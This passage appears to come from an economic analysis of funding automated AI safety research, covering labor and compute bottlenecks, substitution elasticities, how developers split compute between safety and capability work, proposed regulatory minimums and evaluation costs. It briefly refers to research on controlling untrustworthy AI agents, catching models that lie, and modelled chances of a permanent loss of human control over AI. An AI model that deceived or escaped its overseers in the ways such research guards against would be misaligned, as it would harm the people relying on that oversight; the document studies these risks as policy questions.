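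The research would also have to help with products policyholders already sell. According to the article, insurers are likely to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability. They are unlikely to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that would be safer from the start, which some experts think will be necessary. Insurers can also reduce their losses without reducing harm, for example by helping clients hide damaging information. The article describes the kind of cooperation seen among car insurers as the exception.

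The author works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research. Current AI insurance covers small and medium-sized accidents involving customers, where developers already have the most reason to invest.

Nuclear power gives the proposal some support. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators realized that one company's carelessness could ruin the reputation of all of them. They created an institute that inspects plants and conducts research, and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses the inspections in setting premiums. The article describes the result as an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, though it adds that the threat of government action helped. The operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, so insurance alone had not been enough to make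 them cooperate.

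## Why cheap labor stops lowering the cost of research

In the earlier examples, the whole unit cost of research fell, but AI agents directly lower only the price of labor. How much this lowers the cost of a result depends on labor's initial share of that cost and on whether plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute and verification.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a result costs 100, of which 80 is for labor, 15 for compute (including any fee for model access) and 5 for verification. Suppose also that every result needs the same amount of each input. The result would cost 28 if labor became ten times cheaper, 20.8 if it became 100 times cheaper, and 20.08 if it became 1,000 times cheaper. Even free labor would leave a cost of 20. If all three inputs became 100 times cheaper, the result would cost 1.

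Labor's real share of research costs varies widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data that put it at around 70 percent of R&D spending, which would make the floor 30 instead of 20. AI companies spend a larger share on machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training AI models. If labor and machines had to be used in fixed proportions, free labor would have cut that cost by only around a third.

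Compute is already the main cost of some automated safety research. Based on the cost figures given earlier for the experiments by Chen and colleagues, making the agents free would cut costs by 83 percent in the main experiment but only 17 percent in the larger run, where most of the money went to GPUs. Neither percentage accounts for human work.

### When one input can replace another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case, because a team with plenty of labor can plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a team that minimizes its costs uses σ percent more labor per unit of compute. With fixed proportions, σ is 0.

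Let w, r and p be the prices of labor, compute and verification relative to their starting levels, so that all three begin at 1. If the same σ applies to every pair of inputs, the unit cost is

c = 100·(0.80·w^(1−σ) + 0.15·r^(1−σ) + 0.05·p^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 100·w^0.80·r^0.15·p^0.05. If only the price of labor changes, it simplifies to

c = 100·(0.80·w^(1−σ) + 0.20)^(1/(1−σ))

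If σ is below 1, the labor term vanishes as w goes to zero, and the cost settles at a floor:

c_min = 100·0.20^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 1 or more, the cost goes to zero as w goes to zero. When σ is above 1, the labor term grows without limit, and the negative outer exponent turns that growth into a cost that falls to zero.

| σ | Cost when labor is 100 times cheaper | Cost when labor is free | Share spent on compute and verification when labor is 100 times cheaper |
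|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8 | 20 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 4 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2% |

When σ is below 1, compute and verification become the bottleneck as labor gets cheaper, and their share of spending approaches 100 percent. A 1 percent fall in the wage lowers the unit cost by 1 percent times labor's share of spending, so each further 1 percent cut lowers it by less. In the fixed-proportions example, the reduction is 0.8 percent at the start and 0.04 percent after labor has become 100 times cheaper.

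One hard-to-replace input is enough to put a floor under the cost of research. If labor could fully replace compute but not verification, the cost could still never fall below 5.

The table's figures also depend on funders being able to buy as much compute and verification as they want at the old price. Suppose σ is 0.25, labor is free, and a funder has 100 to spend. The funder can spend the 80 that used to pay for labor on compute and verification, buy five times as much of both, and get about 8.5 results instead of one. If no more compute or verification is available at any price, free labor raises output by only 71 percent. If the inputs must also be used in fixed proportions, free labor doesn't raise output at all.

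The price of agent labor may not approach zero either, because agents run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If chips become scarce, both agents and the experiments they run will cost more.

### The floor in the Samuelson condition

With free labor, the Samuelson condition becomes

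n·b·v′(Gₑ) = c_min

and a party that decides alone buys research until b·v′(Gₚ) = c_min. Research worth less than the floor to everyone combined is not worth doing, however cheap labor becomes. Research worth more than the floor to everyone, but less than the floor to each party, is worth doing but finds no private buyer.

Suppose again that there are ten parties and a field whose benefits run out after 100 units. The first unit is worth 10 to each party, or 100 to all of them, so at a unit cost of 100 it only breaks even for society. If all inputs became 100 times cheaper, the parties would buy 90 units, close to the efficient amount of 99. But if only labor becomes cheaper and the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the unit cost stays above 20. That is more than twice what the first unit is worth to any one party, so the parties still buy nothing, while the efficient amount rises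 to about 80. The welfare loss is about 3,200, compared with about 40 if all inputs had become cheaper.

With σ at 0.5, the floor is 4. Free labor then leads the parties to buy 60 units when 96 would be efficient.

The floor on the cost of research also matters when every doubling of research adds the same value. The private and efficient amounts of research are then both proportional to 1/c, where c is the unit cost of research. If labor and other inputs are used in fixed proportions, making labor 100 times cheaper raises both amounts 4.8-fold, and even free labor would raise them only fivefold.

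### O-rings and weak links

The best-known account of this kind of production is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger, however well its other parts worked. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the idea to jobs such as cooking from a recipe, where a cook can get most of the steps right and still ruin the dish.

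In an O-ring model, a project's quality is the product of the qualities of its steps. Suppose agents do four of a research project's five steps at a quality of 0.9 each, but do the fifth, judging the results, at 0.3. The project's quality is then 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.2. Perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 0.3. When Kirgis and colleagues had agents write papers, the papers failed in a similar way, with good engineering but poor judgment.

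Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands one step to a machine has more time for the rest. Suppose a researcher has ten hours for running experiments and judging the results, that the quality of each step is the hours spent on it divided by ten, and that the project's quality is the product of the two. Splitting the time evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An agent that runs experiments at a quality of 0.4 is worse at that step than the researcher was, but it lets the researcher spend all ten hours on judging, which raises the project's quality to 0.4. Comparing people and machines one task at a time would miss this gain.

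Automation also makes the remaining human steps more valuable. In the example, raising the quality of judging by 0.1 originally improved the project by 0.05. With an agent that runs experiments at a quality of 0.8, the same change would improve the project by 0.08. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labor income can therefore rise when machines take over only some tasks.

Baumol's cost disease explains why the floor might rise. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did when the music was new. Yet musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker now produces far more, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Verifying research may become more expensive in the same way if AI raises what the people who can do it could earn elsewhere. In the fixed-proportions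 example, doubling the price of verification would raise the floor from 20 to 25.

Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. He points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Jones gives one reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

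Jones calls such tasks weak links and warns that they may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. An attacker may need to break only one link, for example by using an AI system to hack into a virology lab. This asymmetry hurts safety research if agents make attacks cheap while the cost of a safety result stays near its floor.

### How much of the gain reaches the final product

Economists' best measurements of how bottlenecks limit the gains from cheap AI labor come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work under the developer's supervision,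 and agents that complete whole tasks alone.

The table gives output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Stage of production | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

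Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues argue that releases rose less because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. They estimate that this pattern is consistent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next.

They also derive a limit on the gain when σ is below 1. If the earlier stage produces an unlimited amount but human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by a factor of

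(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where θ is the percentage by which output at that stage rises when the earlier stage produces 1 percent more. If θ is 0.8 and σ is 0.25, the factor is 1.71. This is the same 71 percent gain as in the earlier example in which no more compute or verification was available.

A tool also has a larger effect when used near the end of a process, because fewer human stages come after it. This suggests that agents that can check results would lower the unit cost of research more than agents that produce more drafts.

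The 0.25 estimate has limits as a guide to research. Counting lines of code exaggerates the early gains if agents write longer programs than people would for the same purpose. Demirer and colleagues also assume that people do not move their effort to the bottlenecks, although people probably do. They cannot observe software quality directly. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces they examined and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Some of the additional releases may therefore have been worth little, in which case even the 30 percent figure overstates the gain.

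### Two answers for labor and compute

The tools that Demirer and colleagues studied save developers' time, and software often needs little computing power to test, but AI research needs far more. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between scientists and compute is 1, the lowest value at which there is no floor on the cost of research. Later work has not established whether that assumption is right.

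Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each company's compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor and a company uses 2 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labor and compute can easily replace each other.

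Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because an experiment close to the size of a company's best model uses more chips as that model grows. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that each researcher needs a fixed number of large experiments.

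An invented example shows how the same data can produce both estimates of σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ appears to be 2. But suppose the company's best model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. Each researcher can then run exactly as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced experiments with labor despite this higher relative cost, so σ appears to be zero.

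The data are too weak to settle which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They lacked figures on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The two ratios may define research differently, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about research compute.

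Whitfill and Wu ran several checks, including one using only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage figures. The near-frontier estimate of σ stayed close to zero or below it. The raw-compute estimate usually stayed well above 1, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A σ of 0.89 does create a cost floor, but in the example where labor starts at 80 percent of the cost, that floor is less than a thousandth of a percent of the original cost, too low to matter. Making labor 100 times cheaper would cut the cost to 3.1 percent of the original, compared with 2.5 percent if σ were exactly 1. The choice between the two definitions therefore matters much more than whether the raw-compute estimate is slightly above or below 1.

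Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the estimates as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and compute research teams get and measure the results. Using AI agents in place of additional staff would make the experiment cheaper. Another option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

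### Can AI remove its own bottleneck?

Better AI could lower the floor on research costs by improving the algorithms used in AI research, so that each result needs less compute. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether this could make AI progress accelerate even if companies added no more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For that to happen, on their rough figures, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

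Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in AI models raises productivity by about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which Claude models improved by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be below 9 percent. At this level, AI still helps to improve AI, but the growth rate falls unless companies keep adding other inputs. The gain per point has probably been rising, however, and they do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold above which growth can continue at the same rate without those additions.

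Even that would not necessarily make safety research cheap. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing an algorithm against a clear score, from broad ones that matter in less well-defined work. Progress could speed up in narrow capabilities alone, which would reduce the compute that agents and experiments use but might do little for safety questions that have no clear score.

### Replacement over time

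Inputs that are hard to replace this year may be easier to replace later, because people reorganize work around a cheap input. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that tasks in the US economy are weak links, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. They estimate that US business productivity would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, since better machines for the same tasks soon ran into bottlenecks. The σ between machines and workers measured at one moment therefore understates how far machines can replace workers over several decades.

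The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on an AI tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to identify which tasks had been automated and when. Their forecast gives little reason to expect costs to fall below the floor soon, since annual economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern.

A similar process could happen within AI research. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, but better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The cost floor depends heavily on the share of spending that goes to inputs labor can't easily replace. With σ at 0.5, halving that share from 20 to 10 percent lowers the floor from 4 to 1 percent.

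Agents might also learn to answer questions with smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number, x, for how well researchers can extrapolate from small models to large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of the scale is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 times as many for the same money. A constant x does not affect their estimate of σ, but x would rise if agents became better than people at choosing and interpreting small experiments. In the fixed-proportions example, cutting the compute needed for each result from 15 to 1.5 would lower the floor from 20 to 6.5.

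However, the growth of frontier models can make experiments more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Unless the price of compute falls just as fast, experiments at a fixed fraction of frontier scale cost more each year, and agents must use ever smaller fractions to keep the cost of a result steady. Some improvements may also not show up in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones.

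The evidence on whether safety results from small models extrapolate to larger ones is mixed, since only one of the two agent experiments at Anthropic produced methods that carried over. Cheap agents can keep lowering the cost of a result when small experiments are informative. If a failure appears only in the newest models, however, researchers have to pay for experiments on those models, and the minimum cost of a result may rise with each generation.

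## Compute: safety research against capability research and customers

AI agents run on chips that a developer could instead use to train a stronger model or serve customers. The real cost of an hour of automated safety research is therefore its opportunity cost, the value those chips would have produced in their best other use. This cost can stay high even when the price of an agent-hour is only a few dollars.

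In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company gives American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion running its models for paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. If a customer would pay the $4 that an agent-hour cost in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, then at this average ratio the hour costs Anthropic about 58 cents to supply. But Anthropic reports that customers consistently want more than its compute can serve, so giving an hour to a safety agent means losing a sale, and the true cost is closer to $4.

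The opportunity cost of using a chip for safety research may exceed the revenue the chip would earn from customers. Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic turns away paying work to keep compute for research, which suggests that the company values a research chip above that revenue.

Idle chips would be nearly free to use, but few are idle. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic trains on some of the chips in an Amazon data center in the evening and pauses those runs during the day, when customers need more chips. Developers also order chips long in advance. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes Anthropic's commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Chips available at short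 notice cost more. According to Sacra, a research site for investors, Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

### Why cheaper agents do not favor safety

Suppose a research team has 100 chips, each of which can run either one experiment or one agent. The team's output is √(experiments × agents), as in the earlier case where σ is 1. The team does best by splitting the chips evenly, which gives an output of √(50 × 50), or 50. If better software lets each chip run four agents, 50 chips run 200 agents and the output doubles to 100.

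The same software helps a capability team just as much. Before the software, moving ten chips from capability to safety added 5 units of safety research and reduced capability research by 5 units. With it, the same move adds 10 units and reduces capability research by 10. Each safety result now costs fewer dollars, but producing it still means giving up one capability result.

Customers are the exception, because their use of a chip may not have become more valuable. If it hasn't, a developer has reason to move chips from customers to both safety and capability research. But many customers also run agents, and the same improvement could make them willing to pay more.

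### How a developer divides its research compute

Suppose a developer cares about both kinds of research, and each doubling of the compute for either one adds the same value. If it gives a share s of its research compute to safety and the rest to capability, it tries to maximize

1·ln(s) + 9·ln(1 − s)

The weights are invented. The 1 is what safety output is worth to the developer, and the 9 is what capability output is worth to it. The developer moves compute from one side to the other until the next chip is worth the same on both:

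1/s = 9/(1 − s)

The solution is s = 0.1, so the developer gives safety 10 percent of the compute. Suppose society's weights are 5 for safety and 10 for capability, because strangers gain a great deal from safety and customers gain a little more from capability than the developer can charge them for. Society would then want safety to get one-third. The developer's choice does as much harm as losing 18 percent of the compute and dividing the rest correctly.

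If AI agents double the productivity of both kinds of research, the safety term becomes ln(2s) = ln(2) + ln(s). The extra ln(2) does not depend on s, and the same is true on the capability side, so neither the developer nor society changes its preferred share. The developer does twice as much of both kinds of research, and safety's share stays at 10 percent.

With these returns, even a gain that helped only safety research would leave the share unchanged. The share responds to a one-sided gain only if the value of research falls faster or more slowly. Using η, as before, for how quickly additional research loses value, the developer's choice satisfies

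s/(1 − s) = (w_s/w_c)^(1/η) · (A_s/A_c)^((1−η)/η)

where w_s and w_c are the weights on safety and capability, and A_s and A_c are the productivity of each. The table uses the developer's weights of 1 and 9.

| η | Safety share at equal productivity | Safety research 4 times as productive | Capability research 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
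| 2 | 25% | 14% | 40% |

When η is below 1, the developer moves compute to whichever side has become more productive. If agents help capability research more than safety research, as Chen and colleagues fear, safety's share of compute shrinks. When η is above 1, extra output from a side that has become more productive soon adds little value, so the developer moves compute to the other side. Better agents for safety research would then reduce safety's share, although total safety output would still rise.

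Returns to the two kinds of research may also diminish at different rates. Suppose safety research keeps its logarithmic returns, the value of capability research grows with the square root of its output, and the weights again give safety a 10 percent share. Doubling the productivity of both then cuts safety's share to about 7 percent, even though their relative productivity hasn't changed.

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. In the logarithmic model, this share would mean that the company weights capability about 16 times as heavily as safety. But compute share is a poor measure of what Anthropic values, since some safety work, such as theory, needs little compute.

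Competition probably raises the capability weight. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing as a plan to automate AI research, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On this reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' profits against its public mission. This could raise the weight on safety, but the requirement doesn't set a particular share for it.

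### Should customers or capability research pay?

A regulator that wanted labs to use more compute for safety could have them take it from customers or from capability research, and Gan's model compares the two. In the starting position, which Gan calls full speed, a lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. At that split, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts.

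The regulator wants to make a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

If a lab takes compute for safety research from customers, every capability still arrives on time, and customers get less service in the meantime. If the lab takes it from capability research, progress slows, which has two opposite effects on risk. Safety researchers learn more before each dangerous capability appears, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning matters more, so a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger by about 25 percent more than a chip taken from customers.

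Slower capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when the research is finished. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute and that the lab's compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, halving capability research's share of compute would delay the finish by about four months, and moving one percentage point away from it would cause a delay of about three days.

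The choice therefore depends on what happens to the research chips when the work is finished. If they can all serve customers immediately, the customers' share jumps to 95 percent, so any delay means a large loss of service. Taking compute from customers then removes about a third more danger per unit of lost service than taking it from research. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45 percent, delay loses little service, and taking compute from capability research removes more danger per unit lost. The two options break even at a final customer share of 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Above it, the compute for safety work should come from customers, and below it, some should come from capability research too.

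| Policy | Share of compute for safety | Modeled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Customers pay, most of it early | Over a third at first, 5% in the second half of capability progress | 51% |

Spending early works better because more of the danger still lies ahead, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point at this budget.

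These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example". Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce the 75 percent to 40 percent, another figure from the same example. Nobody has measured how much each chip used for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so the fall from 75 to 51 percent mostly reflects these judgments.

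The result is very sensitive to the productivity of safety research. If safety research were a quarter as effective and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would be 98 percent at full speed and 97 percent with the extra safety compute spread evenly over time. In the other direction, if the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the front-loaded policy lowers it to 14 percent.

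Gan's baseline also includes a one-sided gain like the one described above. For the same compute, capability research becomes ten times as fast by the end, while safety research does not speed up. A variant with a threefold rise in safety productivity changes the best policy very little.

Whether to take the compute from customers or capability research is less stable. Customers who already have little compute lose more with each further chip, so a larger safety budget shifts the burden to capability research. Once the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services, capability research becomes the better source, even if all its chips could later serve customers. The answer also switches from customers to capability research if customers' gains from extra service shrink faster than Gan assumes, or if capability research already takes more than 64 percent of compute,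 because taking one percentage point from a larger share is a smaller proportional cut and causes less delay.

### What one developer's accounts show

Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware lists the underlying figures: Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which at most $2.38 billion (27 percent) went to serving paying customers.

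The remaining 73 percent includes free access to Claude as well as capability research. Tom's Hardware estimates free access at no more than $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. These uses therefore take between 66 and 73 percent. If safety research is 6 percent of that, the rest is between 62 and 69 percent, a range that includes Gan's tipping point of 64 percent. Excluding internal use would lower the range further. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below the tipping point, so the accounts give only weak support to the conclusion.

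The split also changes quickly. According to Gan, paying customers took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, which put the share outside paying customers just below the tipping point. Estimates suggest that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A rule based on one year's accounts might give the opposite answer the next year.

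None of these accounts separates safety from capability. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and assesses it as a whole rather than by workload. Its 6 percent estimate was based on approximate labels for a single week.

### Promised and proposed shares

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Before the four years had passed, it disbanded the team working on controlling such systems.

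Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk, because the promise covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI had used a fifth of its 2023 chips for safety throughout and its total compute had doubled every year, those chips would have made up just over 1 percent of the total after four years.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the logarithmic example, a third is the right share if society values safety output half as much as capability output.

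The AI Futures Project proposes legal minimums instead of promises. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise once regulators had seen that it worked. The group spent less than a week on these proposals and calls them tentative.

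| Proposal or estimate | Safety share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for one week of 2026 | About 6% | Research compute |
| Gan's starting position | 5% | All compute |
| OpenAI's 2023 promise | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 | At least 33% | AI research budgets |
| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | About 5% | All compute |
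| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 25% | All compute |

The figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. The 25 percent minimum would give safety five-sixths of the compute left after serving customers. The starting minimum of 5 percent is about what Gan assumes a lab spends on safety without any rule.

The AI Futures Project and Gan also disagree about where the compute for safety research should come from. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimums would leave customers with more compute than in Gan's starting position and take nearly all of capability research's share. Gan's baseline answer, at least for a small budget, is to take the compute from customers and leave capability research alone. They differ partly because the AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research down, whereas Gan counts the delay as a loss.

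### Telling safety compute from capability compute

A minimum share of compute for safety research works only if someone can check it. Cloud companies can often see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but whether an experiment is safety research depends on its purpose and on how the developer uses the result. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. A regulator would also know much less about an experiment than the company running it.

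The effects can be large when safety research also advances capability. If capability research falls from 50 percent of compute to 5 percent, progress slows to about 32 percent of its former speed, on Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If each unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, a figure that both Gan and the AI Futures Project use, progress slows only to about 44 percent of its former speed. In Gan's scenario, not knowing whether this spillover exists can raise the chance of catastrophe by about six percentage points compared with the best choice. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is adds almost no risk, because it hardly changes which policy is best.

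The AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to publish the code and results from everything they run on the safety compute, which would avoid the need to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. This public goods problem would discourage capability research, which regulators want less of.

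However, companies would avoid using their most advanced code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their newest models. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask outside auditors for more exceptions. As an alternative, it suggests that auditors check private safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights.

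A developer could also get around the minimum for customers by selling model access to another firm, having that firm generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

No government has adopted such minimums in the agreements these proposals discuss. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring their models and hiring outside auditors, but Gan points out that it reserves no compute for safety research.

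### What outside researchers can afford

Researchers outside the large developers cannot move chips from one use to another, so they have to buy compute or persuade someone to donate it. Amazon's cloud business offered compute in addition to grants in the first round of the fund described earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, for experiments beyond what universities can usually run. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 in 2026, along with office space in San Francisco or Berlin and access to local computers. The institute gives priority to projects that use AI to do most of the work, so it already expects cheap agents to replace large teams.

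These programs are small compared with a developer's own resources. If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent in six months on training, research and internal use went to safety, the company spent about $350 million on safety compute. The Alignment Project's fund of £27 million is about a tenth of that.

Donated compute also has an opportunity cost. A cloud company that is short of chips gives up revenue when it donates compute, so its donations may shrink when demand is highest.

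The cost of testing models limits what small grants can fund. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the cost of running many benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks. A single run of one agent on one of these benchmarks, GAIA, can cost $2,829. In another benchmark, PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. This costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $1,300 for an AI model to grade the results.

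A single run is also unreliable. In one benchmark, agents succeeded on 60 percent of tasks on one try, but on only 25 percent when they had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000, more than three times Foresight's largest typical grant. The smallest would pay for only three runs of PaperBench.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the compute that older tests need. For benchmarks made of separate questions, they can remove most of the questions and still rank models in nearly the same order, which cuts compute by a factor of 100 to 200. For benchmarks in which an agent works through many steps, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method exists for benchmarks that require training a new model each time. The tests that are hardest to shrink are also the closest to real work, so they are often the most useful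 for safety.

Much of the spending is duplicated. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same models on the same benchmark, because each usually publishes only the final score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends that they share the full records of each run in a common format, and argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. Sharing would help outside researchers without any new compute, but the group that pays for a run has little reason to do the extra work.

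Cheap agents could reduce that extra work by converting and publishing the records. They cannot reduce the cost of the runs, because most of that money pays for the models under test.

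## Access to frontier models and who captures the savings

A research team with enough money for compute may still need permission to study a frontier model. For example, a team can develop a way to catch a new model lying only if the model's owner lets it study the model, although anyone can use the method once it is published. A public good can therefore depend on an excludable input, which its owner can charge for or refuse to provide.

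Automated safety research uses models both to run agents and as subjects of study. The models that run agents are easy to replace because several companies sell suitable ones, but a model under study may have no substitute. Any funder could have rented the agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiment and downloaded small models similar to the ones it studied, but only Anthropic could have allowed the last test, on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8.

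### Dividing the savings

Suppose a funder values a research result at 100. The labor costs 80, and supplying access to the model costs its owner 15. AI agents then cut the labor cost to 1. (The figures are invented and leave out verification.)

| Labor cost | Terms of access | Price of access | Funder keeps | Owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Owner sells at cost | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | Sole seller knows the funder's valuation | 20 | 0 | 5 |
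| 1 | Owner sells at cost | 15 | 84 | 0 |
| 1 | Sole seller knows the funder's valuation | 99 | 0 | 84 |
| 1 | Same seller, but an open-weight model does the job for 60 in total | 59 | 40 | 44 |

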